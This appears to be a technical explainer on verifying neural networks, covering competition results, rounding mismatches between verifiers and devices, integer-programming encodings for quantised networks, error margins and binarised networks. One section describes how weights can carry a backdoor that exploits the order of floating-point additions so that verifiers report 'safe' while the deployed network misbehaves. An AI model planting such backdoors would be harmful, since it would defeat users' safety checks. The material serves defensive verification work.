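The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes its straight-line bounds on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the competition's main track, or 94 per cent. The results on some of the benchmarks were:

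| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Properties | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Power grid control, with sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| Distorted handwritten digits, with ReLU and sigmoid | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 | 72 |
| Small colour photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |

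The photograph networks have roughly ten thousand times as many parameters as the vowel network. The networks built from formulas allow a more direct comparison with software verifiers, because NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains C programs built in a similar way. ESBMC solved 16 of those 96 programs, while at least two real-valued verifiers solved all 100 competition instances.

Participants vote on which benchmarks count and can tune their tools to them, so the 94 per cent is not a success rate for arbitrary networks. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 robustness properties that the organisers selected to cover a wide range of difficulty.

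Real-valued verifiers can also contain errors. The competition recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include missing counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so a new specialised verifier may no longer take years to write.

### Why a proof over the real numbers can fail on the device

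Rounding makes it difficult for the competition's organisers to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions accepted inputs that exceeded the property's limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool proved the original property while another found a counterexample only to the relaxed one.

In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime library. If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not disprove another tool's "safe" verdict. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different implementation could still judge such borderline cases differently.

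A verifier and a deployed network that round differently can disagree about inputs close to a decision boundary. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit this by looking for a case where the verifier reports "safe" by a tiny margin and the deployed network gives the wrong answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this attack only works if the verifier and the device use different numerical precision.

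Their own attack also works at equal precision, because it exploits the order of additions. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point. If the program adds from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 and the result is 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1, as in exact arithmetic.

Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic and rounds every bound outwards, but cancels the large numbers first. It obtains the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum but excludes the 0 that the device computes. Later neurons can use this value as a switch, leaving the predictions unchanged at 1 and swapping them at 0. The network then behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly on one kind of device. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable to such backdoors.

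An honestly trained network has no such switch. When Manino and colleagues replayed real-valued counterexamples in C, only two of 208 properties gave a different result. The attack matters most when the weights come from someone the user does not trust.

A bit-precise check of the C program would reveal the switch if the program adds in the same order as the device. But graphics processors can change the order from one run to the next, which a single C program does not cover. Quantised networks with wide enough integer accumulators avoid the problem. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get guarantees that hold on the device.

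In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the mathematical network and the running program. The group includes developers of ESBMC and of two real-valued verifiers, Marabou and PyRAT. A guarantee about the program requires either a tool that analyses the program or a proof that the program matches the mathematical network.

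They also criticise VNN-LIB, the language used to specify properties for verifiers. Version 1.0 could not, for example, compare two runs of the same network, which a C harness can do with two function calls. This second argument is now weaker because VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, supports nonlinear conditions and several networks in one property, and every benchmark in the competition's main track now has a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The new language doesn't change the arithmetic, so the implementation gap remains.

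### Rounding and clipping as linear constraints

Integer programming can model the rounding in quantised networks without C code or bit-vectors. A mixed-integer linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 3.4, the solver tries the cases "at most 3" and "at least 4" separately.

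*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) expresses the verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program. A neuron adds exact products, rounds the total down once, and clips it to the range of the number format. The sum is linear because the weights are constants, so only the rounding and clipping need extra variables.

To drop six fractional bits from a whole number p, the encoding introduces a whole number q with

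```
p - 63  <=  64*q  <=  p
```

Exactly one multiple of 64 lies in this range. In the toy classifier from the section on C programs, halving the input 47 gives p = 32 × 47 = 1504. Then 64q must lie between 1441 and 1504, so q must be 23, which is 23.5 truncated.

Clipping at zero needs a variable d that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any possible magnitude of q:

```
z >= 0          z <= M*d
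z >= q          z <= q + M*(1 - d)
```

If d = 1, the second and fourth conditions force z = q. If d = 0, the first and third force z = 0. A negative q makes d = 1 impossible and a positive q makes d = 0 impossible, so z is always the larger of 0 and q. Clipping at the upper limit works the same way in reverse. Interval bounds for each neuron also help here because they allow a smaller M, which permits fewer solutions when the solver ignores the whole-number requirement.

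Mistry and colleagues model only saturation because they consider wrap-around difficult to encode. Encoding wrap-around takes one more integer variable, k. For a ten-bit word, v = r + 1024k with r between −512 and 511 gives exactly the wrapped value r. Their method does not cover sigmoid and tanh because these functions are not piecewise linear.

The equations describe the rounding exactly, but the solver works in double-precision floating point and accepts small errors. Mistry and colleagues write the rounding rule with fractions, dividing p by a power of two and requiring q to lie between the result minus an offset and the result itself. They recommend an offset of 1 − 2^(−2B) for words of B bits. At 16 bits, this differs from 1 by about 0.0000000002, which is less than the error of 0.000000001 they allow when Gurobi, their solver, checks that a number is whole. The solver could therefore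 round an exact 13 down to 12. The version above avoids this because a wrong q breaks its limits by a full unit.

The worked examples give the range of an 8-bit word as −256 to 255, but it is −128 to 127. A user who copies the example would model a device with 9-bit words.

### Where integer programming beats bit-vectors

Mistry and colleagues compared their encoding with bit-vector formulas from the fixed-point theory of Baranowski and colleagues, which Boolector solved. Most of the networks used the 8-bit format (4, 4). The time limit was one hour, except for 60 seconds on the smallest digit network and two hours on TwinStream, a set of artificial networks whose output is always the same constant:

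| Benchmark | Properties | Unfinished, integer programming, one thread | Unfinished, eight threads | Unfinished, bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 16 neurons | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Digits, ten layers of 10 | 100 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Digits, two layers of 256 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TwinStream | 81 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

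On the vehicle collision networks, integer programming took 2.7 seconds on average, while bit-vectors took 25.8 seconds. With eight threads, the solver finished all the properties of the largest digit network, which has about 269,000 parameters, more than 800 times as many as the vowel network.

ACAS Xu is the exception, as the bit-vector method solved 175 of the 180 properties while integer programming solved only 140 with one thread and 160 with eight. Mistry and colleagues suspect that the integer programming solver got stuck in the wrong part of the search space, since running eight differently configured copies helped. As in the comparison by Sena and colleagues, the networks had only four fractional bits, so these results are also for coarsely quantised versions of the original networks.

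They also compared their method with the improved bit-vector encoding by Henzinger and colleagues:

| | Integer programming | Improved bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, mean (median) time | 5.5 s (5.4 s) | 90 s (5 s) |
| Digits, time-outs reported for 400 images | 0 | 82 |
| Clothing, mean (median) time | 5.7 s (5.5 s) | 49 s (4 s) |
| Clothing, time-outs reported for 400 images | 0 | 206 |

The reported speed-ups of 15 and 8.5 are ratios of mean running times. The median times are about the same, so integer programming is no faster on a typical image, but it avoids the very long runs.

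Mistry and colleagues probably report too many time-outs for the bit-vector encoding. The times they give for it match those that Henzinger and colleagues published, so they seem to have taken them from that study. That study included only 391 digit images and 264 clothing images, of which the encoding solved 318 and 194. The new comparison lists the remaining 9 digit images and 136 clothing images as time-outs too, although the solver probably never ran on them. Without these, there would be 73 and 70 time-outs, a total of 143 instead of 288, though integer programming still solves more images.

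The running time of integer programming also stays fairly stable as word length increases, because longer words only change the bounds on the solver's variables, whereas a bit-vector circuit grows with every added bit. This stability makes integer programming attractive for comparing several number formats.

Zhang and colleagues introduced a similar method, QVIP, in 2022. Li and colleagues describe it as an exact encoding of fixed-point weights and operations in integer constraints. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Wu and colleagues extend such an encoding with a gradient-based search for counterexamples and with bound propagation, which narrows the range of each neuron. They report that this scales better than earlier methods on image networks quantised with PyTorch. PyTorch's integer format uses scales and zero points, so it is closer to the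 arithmetic of common 8-bit devices than the single fixed-point format in the 2021 experiments.

With all of these methods, the user has to make sure the equations match the device. Running the network's C code and the equations on the same test inputs can reveal a wrong rounding rule, but it cannot prove that the two always agree.

### Adding a margin for rounding

If quantisation can change an output by at most e, a real-valued proof with a margin of more than e also holds for the quantised network. The two-neuron network from the first section shows how this works. On the box with x₁ from 0.7 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.55, the exact output is

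```
f = the larger of  x1 + 4*x2  and  3*x1 + x2
```

and its minimum is 2.55. A device that truncates its inputs to sixty-fourths lowers each of them by less than 1/64. The first expression then falls by less than 5/64 and the second by less than 4/64, so f falls by less than 5/64, or about 0.078. The device's output must therefore stay above 2.55 − 0.078 = 2.472.

| Requirement | Exact network | Margin argument | Truncating device |
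|---|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 2.47 | holds | proved | holds |
| f ≥ 2.49 | holds | undecided | holds |
| f ≥ 2.51 | holds | undecided | fails |

The real-valued proof alone would have given the wrong answer in the last row. The method is conservative, as the second row shows. The device's true minimum there is 2.5, but the error bound allows for a larger drop than ever occurs on this box.

For a classifier, the margin must cover the errors of two scores, as with lookup tables.

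In larger networks, a small enough error bound is hard to find. Computing the output range of each network and subtracting one from the other gives a loose bound. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and its weight of 0.3 becomes 19/64, or 0.296875. The exact product lies between 0 and 0.3, and the quantised one between 0 and about 0.297. Subtracting the exact range from the quantised one gives an error between −0.3 and about 0.297.

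A differential analysis tracks the error itself. If the stored input is dx away from x and the stored weight is dw away from w, then

```
(w + dw)*(x + dx) - w*x  =  w*dx + dw*(x + dx)
```

With truncated inputs, dx lies between −1/64 and 0, and dw is −0.003125. The error is then between −0.0078 and 0, an interval about 76 times narrower. QEBVerif, a tool that Zhang, Song and Sun introduced in 2023, uses this principle. If the bound is too loose, QEBVerif refines it with integer programming, which takes much longer.

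*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes a faster method. The method represents the values of the original and quantised networks as zonotopes and subtracts one from the other at the end. Rounding and clipping together add one error variable per neuron instead of two. A more precise version adds linear constraints, such as that an output cannot be negative.

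They tested ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits and compared their bounds with QEBVerif's symbolic mode, without the slow refinement. The average widths of the error bounds were:

| Permitted change per input | Zonotope | With constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 26/256 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

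On average, plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds, constrained zonotopes 0.38 seconds and QEBVerif's symbolic mode 0.56 seconds. Property 1 limits a score to about 4 in the networks' own units, so an error bound 1.4 wide can be useful, but one 74 wide is useless. Property 1 also allows two inputs to change by 128/256, almost five times the largest change in the table.

The number of bits made little difference in the larger boxes. When Debbas and colleagues allowed a change of 19/256, both kinds of zonotope bound varied by less than 0.3 per cent between 6 and 10 bits. Most of the bounds' width therefore comes from the size of the box and the loose approximation of the activation functions rather than from quantisation.

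Using these bounds for the margin argument also has little benefit. The method already computes an output range for the quantised network and subtracts a separate range for the original. Checking the property directly on the quantised network's range is at least as precise and needs no real-valued verifier. The margin argument is worthwhile when a differential analysis supplies the error bound, because that bound can be much narrower than either network's output range.

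### Binarised networks, counting and training

A binarised network restricts weights and neuron outputs to −1 and 1. The product of a weight and an input is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a neuron only needs to count agreements. With five inputs and no bias, it outputs 1 if at least three inputs agree with their weights. This rule can be expressed directly with true-or-false variables, so a SAT solver can verify the network without an arithmetic theory.

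Integer programming can also verify binarised networks. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) combines all the wrong classes in a single problem and makes the choice of class a variable, so the solver runs once instead of once per class.

Binarisation can reduce accuracy. The competition includes three binarised networks for road signs. The one with only binary parameters classifies 81.5 per cent of German signs correctly. A network that also has 2,368 real-valued parameters reaches 96.5 per cent, though it receives larger images.

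Counting methods are the better choice for finding out how common failures are, because they calculate the number of violating inputs. A "safe" or "unsafe" verdict does not show this. In the toy classifier, one of nine inputs fails, but the verdict would be the same if one in a billion did. Counting methods suit binarised networks best, since tools for counting the solutions of Boolean formulas already exist. Dividing the count by the number of inputs in the region gives the failure rate only if those inputs are all equally likely.

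Developers can also make a network easier to verify by computing interval bounds for each example during training and penalising the network if the bounds permit a wrong answer. For a quantised network, the intervals must include the rounding. Narrow intervals also determine the behaviour of more ReLUs and clipping steps in advance, which produced most of the speed-up in the encoding by Henzinger and colleagues.

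This kind of training can lower accuracy, and it does not always make verification easy. Ladner and colleagues describe two such networks for small colour photographs, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel. One classifies 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0 per cent both correct and robust. A wider version classifies 85.4 per cent correctly, but the share proved both correct and robust falls to 60.3 per cent. The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.3 per cent of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower one.

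### Which method to use

In every row of the table, a gradient attack on the deployed code is a sensible first step.

| Situation | First choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| At most a few billion possible inputs | a loop over all of them, in the device's own code | the loop must cover every input the device can receive |
| A few dozen neurons in fixed-point C code, with lookup tables or unusual rounding | software model checking | test the harness, and replay every counterexample |
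| A quantised ReLU network with up to a few hundred neurons | integer programming, with a bit-vector solver in parallel | the equations must match the device, and the solver has numerical tolerances |
| A large floating-point network from a trusted source | a real-valued verifier | proofs with a tiny margin may fail on the device |
| A large quantised network and a small input region | a real-valued verifier plus a differential error bound | the margin must exceed the error bound |
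| A binarised network | a SAT solver or integer programming | parameters that are not binary need a different encoding |
| A small network with weights from an untrusted source | software model checking of the deployed code | the code must fix the order of additions |
| Floating-point hardware that changes the order of additions between runs | a move to integer arithmetic, followed by one of the methods above | the accumulator must be wide enough to avoid overflow |
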